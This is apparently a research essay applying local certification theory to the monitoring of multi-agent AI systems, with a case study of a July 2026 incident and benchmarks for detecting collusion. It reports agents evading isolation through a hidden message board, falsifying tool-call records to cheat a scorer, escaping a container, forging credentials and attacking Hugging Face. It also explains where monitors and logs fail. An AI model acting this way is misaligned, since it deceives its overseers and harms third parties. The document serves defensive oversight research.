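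Proving that no tool is complete requires much larger labels. For every set *S* of tools, consider the deployment in which A has the first parts of the tools in *S* and B has the second parts of all the others. All 2^1000 of these deployments are safe. If two of them had the same labels at both ends of the link, we could combine team A from one with team B from the other. At least one of the two possible combinations would contain a complete tool, yet every monitor would accept it. So the two labels must hold 1,000 bits between them, as much as a full inventory of either team.

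The shape of a graph can take the place of the inventory. A graph is *symmetric* if at least one node can move to another node's place, with the others rearranged as needed, and the same places remain connected. Göös and Suomela connect two asymmetric networks of the same size by a long path. The whole graph is symmetric only if the two networks have the same shape. There are so many possible shapes that the labels on the path need order *n*² bits, the same order as a complete map. By their counting argument, a graph of about 10,000 nodes requires at least 1.8 million bits per label if monitors have radius 1. An operator who wants local monitors to confirm that two teams delegated work in exactly the same pattern could face this bound.

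### Proving that something doesn't exist

Proving that a graph has no coloring can require much larger labels than proving that it has one. Suppose an edge means that two episodes must not share a server, and there are three servers. An assignment that keeps all such pairs apart is a proper coloring with three colors. To prove that one exists, each label gives the episode's server, which takes 2 bits. Göös and Suomela show that proving none exists takes labels of at least order *n*²/log *n* bits, barely less than a complete map.

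The proof resembles the example of the two teams. Each half of a graph encodes a set, about log *n* chains of nodes connect the halves, and the graph has a proper coloring with three colors exactly when the two sets share an element. Proving that there is no such coloring therefore means proving that the sets share no element. The labels on the connecting chains must carry order *n*² bits in total, or order *n*²/log *n* bits per chain.

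In *Reductions in local certification*, Esperet and Zeitoun (2025) extend this bound to other properties by using local changes to convert one graph problem into another.

| Property | Proving that it holds | Proving that it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A ring has an even number of nodes | 1 bit | Order log *n* |
| Two colors are enough | 1 bit | Order log *n* |
| Three colors are enough | 2 bits | At least order *n*²/log *n* |
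| Some route visits every node once and returns to its start | At most order log *n* | At least order √*n*/log *n* |

Labels must be large even when the graph is sparse. If no node has more than four neighbors, proving that the graph can't be colored with three colors takes labels of at least order *n*/log *n* bits, according to Esperet and Zeitoun. Listing every edge takes order *n* log *n* bits.

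The safety claim "No harmful combination of these agents' outputs exists" has the same form as "No coloring exists", since both are about every possible combination. Short labels probably can't certify it unless something restricts the combinations. A developer who claims that short labels are enough should be able to name the restriction.

Some negative claims need only small labels or none. Monitors can check "No transcript contains a leaked password" without labels. Göös and Suomela prove that in a connected graph, the opposite of any locally checkable property needs only order log *n* bits, because the labels can direct every monitor to a node where the original check fails. The negative claims that need large labels are about combinations whose parts may be anywhere in the graph. "No episode assembled a harmful object" needs much smaller labels, because each monitor has to judge only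 what its own episode assembled. But this claim is weaker, because it doesn't cover what someone could assemble later.

These lower bounds are also worst-case results, so typical deployments may need smaller labels. Baterisna and Chang (2025), in *Optimal local certification on graphs of bounded pathwidth*, prove that order log *n* bits are enough for any rule in monadic second-order logic, including "Three colors are not enough", if the graph is similar enough to a path, as measured by its *pathwidth*. Pathwidth is defined by assigning each node an interval on a line so that the intervals of connected nodes overlap. It is one less than the largest number of intervals that overlap at any point, when the intervals are chosen to make that number as small as possible.

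Limiting how many episodes run at once may keep labels small. If two episodes exchange data only while both are running, and at most ten run at once, their running times serve as the intervals and the pathwidth is at most 9. A shared file that stays in use would count as running the whole time. As with treewidth, the constant factor may still be too large.

Computational difficulty alone doesn't force labels to be large either. Esperet and Zeitoun describe a property that needs labels of only order log *n* bits even though it is coNP-hard, meaning that deciding it is at least as hard as deciding whether a graph has no proper coloring with three colors. The bounds also assume a prover with unlimited computing power, so they don't rule out shorter cryptographic proofs that a real agent couldn't forge.

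Developers can also avoid these bounds by giving up completeness, since the bounds apply only to schemes that accept every safe deployment. In the example with two teams, the operator could number the tools and let team A hold only parts of odd-numbered tools and team B only parts of even-numbered ones. Each monitor can enforce this rule on its own episode without labels. The rule forbids many harmless inventories, but that may be a minor drawback compared with having a guarantee that local monitors can provide.

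### Reading farther to shorten labels

Labels can be shorter if monitors read more of them. Ostrovsky and colleagues show how this works for step counts. In their example, the nodes that are 45, 46 and 47 steps from the root form a block. Together they store the number 45 (101101 in binary), with 2 bits in each node. The next block must store 48, and monitors check this by passing the pieces along. With *t* nodes per block, labels take order (log *n*)/*t* bits, and no scheme with radius *t* can do better than this order.

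The savings are modest at realistic sizes because each node also needs about 5 bits to show its position in the block, the direction of the root, and where one block ends and the next begins. In the example, this makes the labels 7 bits long, one bit longer than the 6-bit counts they replace. For 14-bit counts, blocks of seven nodes would halve the labels to 7 bits, but the check takes 3*t* rounds of messages, so a verdict could depend on labels up to 21 steps away instead of one.

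Filtser and Fischer (2026), in *Near-Resolution of the Tradeoff Conjecture in Distributed Proof Labeling Schemes*, proved that a similar exchange works for every property on every graph. If *p*-bit labels work at radius 1, labels of order *p*/*t* bits (or constant size, if that is larger) work at a radius of order *t* log *n*. For example, certifying a minimum-weight spanning tree takes order log² *n* bits at radius 1 but only a constant number at a radius of order log³ *n*. For 10,000 nodes, log³ *n* is about 2,350. In nearly all deployments of that size, a monitor with this radius would see the whole graph.

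Filtser and Fischer showed that labels don't always shrink in proportion to the number of nodes in view, which can grow much faster than the radius. In some graphs, every view contains a fixed share of all the nodes, but labels still shrink only in proportion to the radius.

For AI agents, widening the radius to shorten labels is probably not worthwhile when the labels are already short. A 14-bit label takes up almost no space compared with a transcript, whereas a wider radius requires each monitor to access labels from more episodes. The reduction is more useful for large labels. If the graph is wide enough, a universal scheme by Ostrovsky and colleagues with a radius of 40 would cut the 560,000-bit list of edges to about 56,000 bits per label, but each monitor would still have to reassemble the whole list and check the property on it.

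## What makes labels trustworthy

Soundness protects against false labels but not against a false log. Let *C* be what the agents did and *Ĉ* what the log shows. If every monitor accepts under a sound scheme, then *Ĉ* has the property, but the operator still needs a reason to believe that *C* has it.

The earlier cap on transfers shows how the two can differ. Six episodes had 20, 15, 30, 0, 25 and 20 transfers, for a total of 110, which exceeded the cap of 100. In the first three rows of this table, the labels are correct for the record the monitors read, so every monitor accepts.

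| Condition | What happens if it fails | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The log shows what happened | Episode 3's log shows 15 transfers instead of 30. The labels 20, 35, 50, 50, 75, 95 pass. | Software outside the agent's reach writes the log, and a second system keeps its own record |
| Every episode is in the graph | Episode 3 is missing, and episode 4 continues from episode 2. The labels 20, 35, 35, 60, 80 pass. | Chained and signed records |
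| Every edge is in the graph | The link between episodes 3 and 4 is missing, so episode 4 starts a new count. The labels 20, 35, 65 and 0, 25, 45 pass. | An inventory of everything that episodes share |
| Every alarm counts | A monitor raises an alarm, and the run continues. | A run that stops unless its monitors accept |

Gaps in the record affect some properties more than others. A missing episode can make a total appear to be below a cap when it isn't. It can't make the rule "Some person approved this release" appear satisfied when nobody approved the release, although a forged log entry could.

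### The July 2026 incident

All four conditions failed to some degree in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board on a shared service for installing software packages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

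Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents looked for a general way to cheat the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

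A graph of the connections OpenAI intended would have no edges between these agents, so a monitor with any radius would read only one transcript. The board actually put all of them within two steps of each other, which creates about 719,000 connected pairs. Labels on the intended graph would not have revealed this, because each agent had received its benchmark task from a person and could truthfully have written a step count of 1 and passed. But in METR's random sample of 30 agents, 9 had taken on assignments that came, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinating agent.

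Adding the board to the graph would have supplied most, but not all, of the missing edges. OpenAI estimated that the board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package service. METR also found agents exchanging files outside that service.

Some of the inputs were also false. Agents had deliberately falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined, or about 7%. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the AI classifiers that searched the transcripts missed some cases the investigators knew about, and more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

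The agents falsified these records because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. In the cases METR saw, their reasoning about tampering was always about fooling the scorer, not people. Label designers face a similar risk, because an agent that expects a failed check to lower its score has an incentive to change whatever the check reads.

The two investigations seem to disagree about how far the tampering reached. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that reach its graders or monitors. METR says that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it read. Both could be right if the monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI meant only changes to existing entries, since METR never saw an attempt to change those succeed. It seems safer to assume that a log can contain false outputs even if nobody has edited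 it.

Most of the transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. METR estimated that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. If each action independently had a 10% chance of being missing, a monitor that needed three particular actions to recognize a violation would lack at least one of them about 27% of the time.

### What the monitoring saw

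OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. On July 5, after the service had failed, another alert led responders to evidence that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service, which erased the board. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents had a new board the next day.

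In the theory's terms, at least two nodes had rejected, but the system as a whole still passed. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 alert did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication, and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

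The attack on Hugging Face itself lasted from July 11 to July 13, and no one connected any alert at OpenAI to it at the time. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's next alert came on July 19, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. On July 20, OpenAI made the connection to the Hugging Face attack.

The monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed what they were doing so openly. But OpenAI made this estimate after the incident, and it used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behavior.

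### Records outside the agents' reach

The first remedy is to write the log with software that the agent can't modify and immediately send each entry to another machine. A separate process on the same machine may not be enough. On July 19, agents escaped a container and gained full control of the machine running it. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines and is adding sensors to the host machines.

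To expose later changes, the logging software can chain its records. Let *r*ᵢ be record *i*, and let *H* be a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. Nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same output. The software computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ).

Changing or removing record 3 changes *h*₃ and every later value. A monitor that obtained *h*₆ from another machine can recompute the chain and find the mismatch. As in a running count, each value is computed from the previous value and the local record. But the check is secure only against agents with limited computing power. The theory's prover has no such limit, so it could search for a false record with the same hash.

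Without the copy on another machine, an intruder who controlled the logging software could rewrite record 3 and recompute everything after it. The intruder could also delete the most recent records, because a shortened chain is still valid. If the other machine saves the newest value every minute, only about the last minute of records is vulnerable.

A digital signature on each record proves that someone with the secret key wrote it, so the key needs protection too. On July 13, the agents obtained the package service's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials that the service accepted. If the logging software had kept its key where the agents could get it, they could have signed false records the same way.

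Neither chains nor signatures would have exposed the falsified tool calls in July, because the outputs were already false when they entered the log. Detecting them requires a second record from the other end of the interaction. For example, if an agent's log shows that it sent a file to a server, the server's log should show that it received the same file.

METR used a comparison of this kind to check how complete its data were, taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. With 100 samples, an estimated share near 90% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so an operator can distinguish a log missing 10% of activity from one missing 30%. The method fails if the agents can alter both records. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the copy of the board it received, but couldn't rule it out,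 because the agents had gained administrator access to the service before OpenAI made the copy.

### An inventory of what agents share

An inventory for the interaction graph should list every resource through which one episode could affect what another reads, whatever the resource is meant for. OpenAI knew that its agents shared the package service, and had given them shared credentials for it, but hadn't anticipated that they would use it to communicate.

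Private notes can create edges too. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication often began when an agent left a note or file in an external system, usually as memory for itself. Other agents noticed it and realized they could use the same place to collaborate.

The operator can test the inventory by having one episode write a random string wherever it can and checking whether any other episode can find it. If another episode finds the string, that proves an edge exists. Failing to find it is only weak evidence of isolation, because a capable agent may find a route that the test didn't try. OpenAI plans to have its own models test isolation regularly and to add tripwires, which are traps meant to expose intruders.

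Removing a shared resource is more reliable than monitoring it, and OpenAI eventually removed the package service from this research environment. If a resource has to stay, the graph should connect it to every episode that can reach it, including those with no recorded use. This gives monitors far more to read, but a claim that two agents had no contact then depends on enforced isolation rather than the absence of log entries.

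### Alarms that stop something

Under the one-alarm rule, the whole system passes only if every node accepts. A monitor that never ran hasn't accepted, and neither has one that raised an alarm nobody has read yet. Most monitoring does the opposite and lets a run continue unless somebody stops it. To apply the rule as the theory states it, the software running the agents would have to require a recent acceptance from every monitor before each new stage of work.

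OpenAI is partly moving toward this. It is working on infrastructure to end an evaluation automatically if paged staff don't respond within a short time, and on tools that halt all runs of a given type at once. It also now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Automatic stops make false alarms more disruptive, so they probably suit a few severe violations better than every flag.

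An automatic stop would also have addressed the June 27 failure, in which people read the alarm, identified its cause and let the run continue. With a rule set in advance that any unsanctioned channel between agents ends the run, the staff on call would not have had to judge how serious the channel was.

### A prover that sees one episode

In the theory, the prover sees the whole graph before it writes any label, but an agent sees only its own episode and whatever others have passed to it. Even an honest agent may therefore be unable to write a correct label.

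*Locally Restricted Proof Labeling Schemes (Full Version)* (Emek, Gil and Kutten, 2022) studies provers with limited views. In a network of *n* nodes, the honest prover computes each label from the nodes within (log *n*)^*c* steps, for some constant *c*. For 10,000 nodes, this is about 13 steps if *c* is 1 and 177 if *c* is 2. Soundness still requires the monitors to catch every violation, even if a dishonest prover sees the whole network.

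For many properties, no such scheme exists, however large the labels. If honest labels depend only on nodes within *r* steps, a monitor that sees *r* + 1 steps can compute its own label and its neighbors' labels, then run the check on those instead of the agents' labels. Labels of this kind can therefore exactly certify only properties that monitors with a slightly wider view could check without them. For example, they can't certify "At most one episode used the signing key" in a large deployment, because that rule fails the indistinguishability test at every radius much smaller than the graph.

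When agents run one after another, each can write a label that depends on the entire history after reading only its own episode and the previous label. The label can be a step count, a running count or the state of a rule. An agent can't write the identifier of an episode that may use the key next week, or a subtotal that includes parallel work it hasn't seen.

Where agents can't relay labels like this, Emek and colleagues relax the property. Their monitors must accept every good graph and reject every graph that is far from good, but they may accept anything in between. A graph with *m* edges is far from having no rings if breaking every ring requires removing more than δ*m* edges. Then labels of order log *n* bits are enough to certify that a graph has no rings, that a directed graph has no loops, or that a graph can be colored with *k* colors.

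The method works for any property that has an ordinary scheme, provided that every part of a graph with the property also has it, and that separate graphs with the property still have it when taken together. These conditions justify certifying small clusters separately and tolerating a few unchecked edges between them. The method adds only order log *n* bits to the original labels.

The relaxation can be too loose for safety. In a delegation graph with 20,000 edges and δ = 0.01, monitors could accept up to 200 separate rings of agents whose work no human requested, because removing one edge from each ring would break them all. This may be good enough for measuring how orderly a deployment is, but not for enforcing a rule that allows no violations.

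Approximation is more useful for questions about how much work is needed. Suppose an operator wants people to read at least one transcript from each handoff, but as few transcripts as possible overall. This is the minimum vertex cover problem. Emek and colleagues show that locally computed labels of order log *n* bits can certify that a selection is at most 2(1 + ε) times the minimum size, for any fixed ε above 0. With ε = 0.1, the monitors would accept the smallest selection and reject any more than 2.2 times as large.

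The software that launches the agents can often write the labels most easily, since it already has the information about who delegated what to whom. If the scheme is sound and the inputs are correct, a bug in this software can't make the monitors miss a violation.

### Tolerating honest mistakes

Labeling errors can still cause false alarms. The method of Garncarek and colleagues avoids these if no monitor has more than one wrong label within three steps. Each monitor tests the labels in that range as they are and with every possible change to a single label. It accepts if any of these versions passes the original check at every node within two steps.

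Neighboring monitors might accept because of incompatible corrections, which would let a real violation pass. Garncarek and colleagues therefore prove separately for each property that neighbors' corrections must agree. They don't cover running counts, but a short argument extends the method to these counts when episodes form a line. In the middle of the line, two neighboring monitors' original checks link the same five labels, and the trusted transfer counts determine the differences between those labels. The two corrected versions must therefore agree on all five labels or differ on all five. Each correction changes at most one label, so the versions can differ on at most two and must agree on all five. Near the ends, the monitors share fewer labels, but the argument still works when it also uses the known starting count of 0.

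Suppose the six episodes make 20, 15, 30, 0, 25 and 5 transfers, for a permitted total of 95, and a copying error turns the second label from 35 into 53. The labels are then 20, 53, 65, 65, 90 and 95. The ordinary check raises alarms at episodes 2 and 3, but the tolerant monitors change 53 back to 35 and accept. In the earlier violation, by contrast, episode 4 wrote 55 instead of 65, and later episodes continued from the false number. Changing 55 to 65 only moves the error to episode 5. No single change works for the monitors at episodes 3, 4 and 5, so all three raise alarms.

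The method needs more computation as the tolerance grows. With 7-bit labels on a line, a monitor that tolerates one error must try 890 versions of the labels it reads. To tolerate three errors, it must read 15 labels and try over 900 million versions, unless it uses a cleverer search. The method also requires errors to be spread out. If 1,200 agents share one resource and the graph includes that resource as a node, the agents are all within two steps of each other, so a method that tolerates one error could handle only one wrong label among all of them.

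### Written reasoning as a label

The reasoning an agent writes alongside its actions works as an informal label and can show a monitor things that the actions alone don't. It was very informative in July, when, according to OpenAI, the models were highly explicit in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive the scorer. METR noticed that the agents seemed uninterested in manipulating their reasoning, even though they worked hard to falsify their actions.

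Nothing guarantees that an agent's written reasoning gives its real reasons. Suppose an agent takes the same actions for a good reason in one run and a bad reason in another. If it writes the good reason in both runs, a monitor sees identical transcripts and must accept both or reject both.

Training can accidentally make a model less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that counted only openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

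Training against an agent's written reasoning can remove the evidence of a violation without changing the behavior. Formal labels don't have this weakness. If training rewards an agent for passing a sound check on trusted inputs, the agent can get the reward only by complying or corrupting the inputs, not by labeling a violation more cleverly.

Free text can also influence the monitor that reads it, which can't happen when the monitor is a program that checks whether 65 + 0 equals 55. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyze the July transcripts and found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One reviewer didn't make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code with a deliberately innocuous description. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. METR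 saw no specific evidence that either reviewer was lying.

### Labels as a channel

If agents can read each other's labels, the labels can add an edge to the graph. A 1,000-character free-text label can carry about 8,000 bits at 8 bits per character. If 1,200 agents each wrote one, they could exchange 1.2 MB in total. With 14-bit labels, the limit would be 2.1 kB.

The more important limit is how much choice the check leaves. If *m* labelings of the same deployment would all pass, agents can send log₂ *m* bits by choosing among them. A running count leaves no choice once the transfers are fixed, because only one sequence of labels passes. An agent can still send a little information by deciding how many transfers to make, but those transfers appear in the log.

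The copied identifier can carry more information. If no episode used the signing key, any identifier passes as long as all the labels match, so whoever chooses it can send 14 bits to the whole deployment. The monitors can't tell that nobody used the key, so they can't enforce a rule that agents write 0 in this case. One solution is to add to each label its episode's distance from the one that used the key, which proves that the identifier belongs to a real user of the key. The monitors would then accept either this proof or a label of 0 everywhere.

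A fixed format should therefore have a fixed length and a short list of permitted values, with only one correct value wherever possible. Keeping the labels where monitors can read them and agents can't is better still. For example, the software around the agents can carry a running count from one episode to the next without showing it to either agent. The agents then can't communicate through the labels, but they may still communicate through their ordinary work.

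## Detecting collusion across agents and episodes

When checking for collusion, local monitors can certify only that two groups of agents exchanged nothing. But agents on a shared task usually have to exchange something, and then monitors can only estimate whether the evidence fits collusion better than honest work.

### Compartment labels

Suppose an operator wants to show that the agents working for two competing customers had no contact. Each episode carries a *compartment label*, 0 for the first customer's side and 1 for the second's. Its monitor makes two checks:

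1. The label is the same as every neighbor's label.
2. If the log shows that the episode ran for one of the two customers, the label is that customer's number.

If no path joins the two groups, the operator can write 0 on every episode connected to the first customer's agents, directly or through other episodes, and 1 on the rest. Every edge then joins two episodes with the same label, and all monitors accept. If a path joins the groups, its two ends must carry 0 and 1 to pass the second check, so the label changes somewhere along the path and sets off alarms, as with the copied identifier for the signing key.

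Compartment labels take one bit per episode for two groups and 7 bits for 100 groups, however many episodes there are. Göös and Suomela use a similar one-bit label to prove that no path joins two given nodes, though they don't discuss AI agents. Compartment labels need a disconnected graph, unlike the copied identifier, which worked only in a connected one. In the connected networks that Feuilloley takes as standard, the claim of separation would always be false.

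The operator can assign compartment labels before any agent starts, since the labels don't depend on what happens later. The surrounding software can then block any episode from reading a file from another compartment. In the twelve-episode deployment, two shared files connect agent A to the others: the test results from C0 and the plan that B2 reads. No labels can certify A's separation while either file is shared. If neither is shared, the operator can label A's four episodes 0 and the other eight 1.

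Requiring equal labels is stricter than necessary. Suppose an auditing episode reads reports from both groups and neither group ever sees its output. Nothing has passed between the groups, but the auditing episode joins them in the graph, so at least one monitor raises an alarm. If the log shows the direction in which data flowed, two bits per episode solve this problem. They show whether the episode's output can reach the first group and whether it can reach the second. Monitors check that:

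- an episode in a group has that group's bit;
- an episode has every bit of any episode that reads its output;
- no episode has both bits.

Each bit spreads backward along every path into its group, so any episode that has paths into both groups would need both bits. The auditing episode needs neither bit, so it passes.

### What separation leaves open

Agents can act alike without exchanging anything. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) warn that agents built on the same model are more likely to converge on a *Schelling point*, an option that each chooses because it expects the others to choose it. For example, two copies of a model bidding in the same auction might add the same profit margin to their costs.

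Adding such influences to the graph doesn't help. If the model's training is a node, it has an edge to every episode of that model, and labels can't separate any two copies. Adding a shared system prompt or public price feed has the same effect. The operator therefore has to leave some common sources out of the graph, and the certificate covers only the exchanges that remain in it. The certificate also depends on a complete inventory of channels, which OpenAI didn't have in July 2026.

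Whether this allows collusion depends on the definition. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* requires that the members of a group communicate, even if only through intermediaries or by observing each other's past actions, and that they all then act harmfully. Agents without such contact can't collude in this sense, but they can still coordinate in ways that cause harm, such as when two isolated agents inflate their bids in the same way and a customer pays too much.

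### Testing for an unknown subgroup

When agents have to communicate, a monitor can compare how probable the evidence is under collusion and under honest work. Let *X* be the evidence, such as a suspicion score for each agent. If only one group *G* could be colluding, and the monitor knows both distributions, it should use the *likelihood ratio*

Λ_G(*X*) = *p*_G(*X*) / *p*₀(*X*),

where *p*_G is the probability (or density) of the evidence if *G* colludes and *p*₀ is the same if nobody does. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects more collusion than one that raises an alarm when this ratio is high enough.

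In practice, the monitor doesn't know which agents to suspect. Among *n* agents there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 groups of two or more, which is 11 groups for four agents and over a million for 20. The interpretability paper describes two ways to combine their ratios, taking the largest or a weighted average:

Λ_max(*X*) = max over *G* of Λ_G(*X*), and Λ_avg(*X*) = Σ π(*G*) Λ_G(*X*),

where the weights π(*G*) add up to 1. The largest ratio also identifies the most likely suspects.

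For example, suppose that honest agents' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0, that colluders' scores follow one with mean 2, that both distributions have standard deviation 1, and that all the scores are independent. The natural logarithm of a group's ratio is the sum of 2*s* − 2 over its members' scores *s*. If four agents score 2.1, 1.6, 0.2 and −0.5, they contribute 2.2, 1.2, −1.6 and −3.0 to this sum. The first two agents form the most suspicious group, with a ratio of *e*^3.4, or about 30. The plain average over all 11 groups is only 3.7, because most groups include at least one agent with a low score. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since each test has its own threshold.

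A *uniformly most powerful* test would detect collusion at least as well as any other test with the same false-alarm rate, whichever group was colluding. The paper reports that nobody has found one for this problem and that there probably isn't one. In the example above, no such test exists, because the best way to detect collusion between agents 1 and 2 is to add their scores and ignore the others, while the best way to detect it between agents 3 and 4 is to add only those two agents' scores.

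The best test also depends on whether collusion leaves a few strong signs or many weak ones. The paper shows this with two limiting cases, but it also holds with ordinary numbers. Suppose a monitor scores 100 messages, honest scores again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each test has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Effect of collusion | Detection using the highest score | Detection using the total score |
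| --- | --- | --- |
| One score rises by 5 | 90% | 3% |
| All 100 scores rise by 0.5 | 6% | Over 99% |

A monitor that searches through many groups also needs more evidence. If colluding agents always output the same coin flip, as in the earlier two-bit example, ten matches in a row are strong evidence against one pair chosen in advance. But 20 honest agents form 190 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair matches ten times in a row is about 17%. With 20 flips each, the chance that any pair matches every time drops to about 0.02%.

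Averaging has an advantage when evidence accumulates over several rounds. If the agents are honest and the model of honest behavior is right, the average ratio has an expected value of 1 in each round. The monitor can then multiply the ratios as they arrive, and the chance that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Four rounds like the one in the example would bring the product to about 190. The largest ratio lacks this guarantee because picking the best-fitting group each round pushes its expected value above 1. The paper recommends this kind of sequential testing but leaves large-scale trials to future work.

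### NARCBench and HELIOS

The same paper introduces HELIOS, a framework for applying such tests to a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. HELIOS scores each agent's activations with a *probe*, a small classifier, and then combines the scores. This requires access to every agent's activations, which a company has for its own models but its customers usually don't.

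NARCBench is the paper's benchmark for these detectors. Its core has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents chooses between two options. Each scenario runs once with honest agents and once with two colluders, who have secret instructions and a private channel. In one scenario, a hospital's largest donor wants a liver to go to the patient with the weaker medical case. The researchers kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders clearly coordinated and voted as instructed, and trained the probes on those.

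The study compared five ways of combining the agents' data. Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, and Deception Split subtracts the mean of the two lowest scores from the mean of the two highest. Both are versions of the largest-ratio test if scores are independent and normally distributed. Because of that assumption, they test for agents whose activations are individually unusual, and could miss agents whose scores are linked but look ordinary separately. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are. The other two methods are trained classifiers.

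In the most striking test, colluders playing blackjack hide messages in table talk. One keeps track of the cards and signals when the odds are good, and the other adjusts its bets. Each pair invents its own code. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant that the partner should sit out the next hand. With probes trained only on the committee scenarios, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of the four models tested. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

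On two of the models, all five methods did about this well. But on GPT-OSS-20B, Activation Alignment reached 0.99, no other method exceeded 0.77, and Deception Split scored 0.40, worse than guessing. An operator has to choose a method before knowing which one will work, so the best method's score overstates the performance to expect. Detection was also weaker on other kinds of tasks, such as code review and news writing. On Llama-3.1-70B, the strongest model, the best method caught only 38% of collusion in these tasks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

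Language models that read only the table talk had mixed results:

| Reader | Collusion games flagged, of 20 | Honest games flagged, of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, no hints | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-4 31B, no hints | 20 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no hints | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with a description of card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with examples of collusion in committees | 11 | 0 |
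| Claude Sonnet 5, with a description and examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |

Without hints, none of the readers could separate the two kinds of game. But the last row shows that the table talk contained enough evidence to do so, even though the examples used different codes. The readers without hints failed because they didn't know what to look for, and a monitor in a real deployment usually doesn't know either.

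All these colluders had instructions to collude. To test collusion that arises without such instructions, the researchers used an environment built by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents review each other's work. A bug cuts the agents' messages short, so neither can properly check the other's work, but they sometimes accept it anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Claude Sonnet 5 identified only 2 of these in which the agents stated the coordination in their justifications or reflections.

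The committee-trained probes did poorly here. The best method reached 0.73, and three of the five were close to 0.5. The researchers acknowledge that the agents may have shown poor judgment rather than colluded deliberately. If so, they often had no coordination to state, and the figure of 2 in 229 is weak evidence of how well agents hide it.

### Instruction or decision

In NARCBench, every colluder had a secret instruction and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, without detecting whether the agent followed it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested whether probes do this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, using a larger benchmark in which some agents received the instruction but refused it.

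Each committee has three to eight agents, who discuss a choice for four rounds and then vote. The abstract lists 2,500 committee episodes and 1,476 code-review episodes, each covering a whole group discussion, but the main committee comparison uses 2,900 episodes, of which 1,000 are collusion attempts and 1,900 are not. In 300 of those 1,900, some agents are *decliners*, who receive the colluders' exact instruction and private invitation, plus a note saying that they have decided not to take part. Other episodes include agents who coordinate privately for honest reasons or openly favor the option that colluders would push.

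NARCBench's method, retrained on the new data, couldn't tell colluders from decliners (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of decliners.

The new probe, trained with decliners treated as honest, separated them from colluders with an AUROC of 1.00, but it could still have been relying on the instruction and the decliners' extra note. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the context and recomputed the activations for the same public messages. The AUROC fell to 0.61. In repeat tests it fell to 0.75 on code review and to 0.80 and 0.77 with two other models, so the instruction seems to account for most of the signal but not all of it.

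Part of the drop may instead have occurred because the probe's training data included no contexts with these parts missing. A separate comparison avoids this problem by leaving the prompts intact. In some episodes, the colluders never acted on their instruction, meaning they neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe still flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted.

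The original probes used the wrong *p*₀ in the likelihood ratio. If the honest examples include no agents with a suspicious instruction, the ratio will be high for any agent that receives one. A better search over groups can't correct this. One of Mohsin and Rahman's search methods identified the exact set of colluders before the vote without being given their number, but Mohsin and Rahman attribute this mainly to the probe detecting which agents had the instruction.

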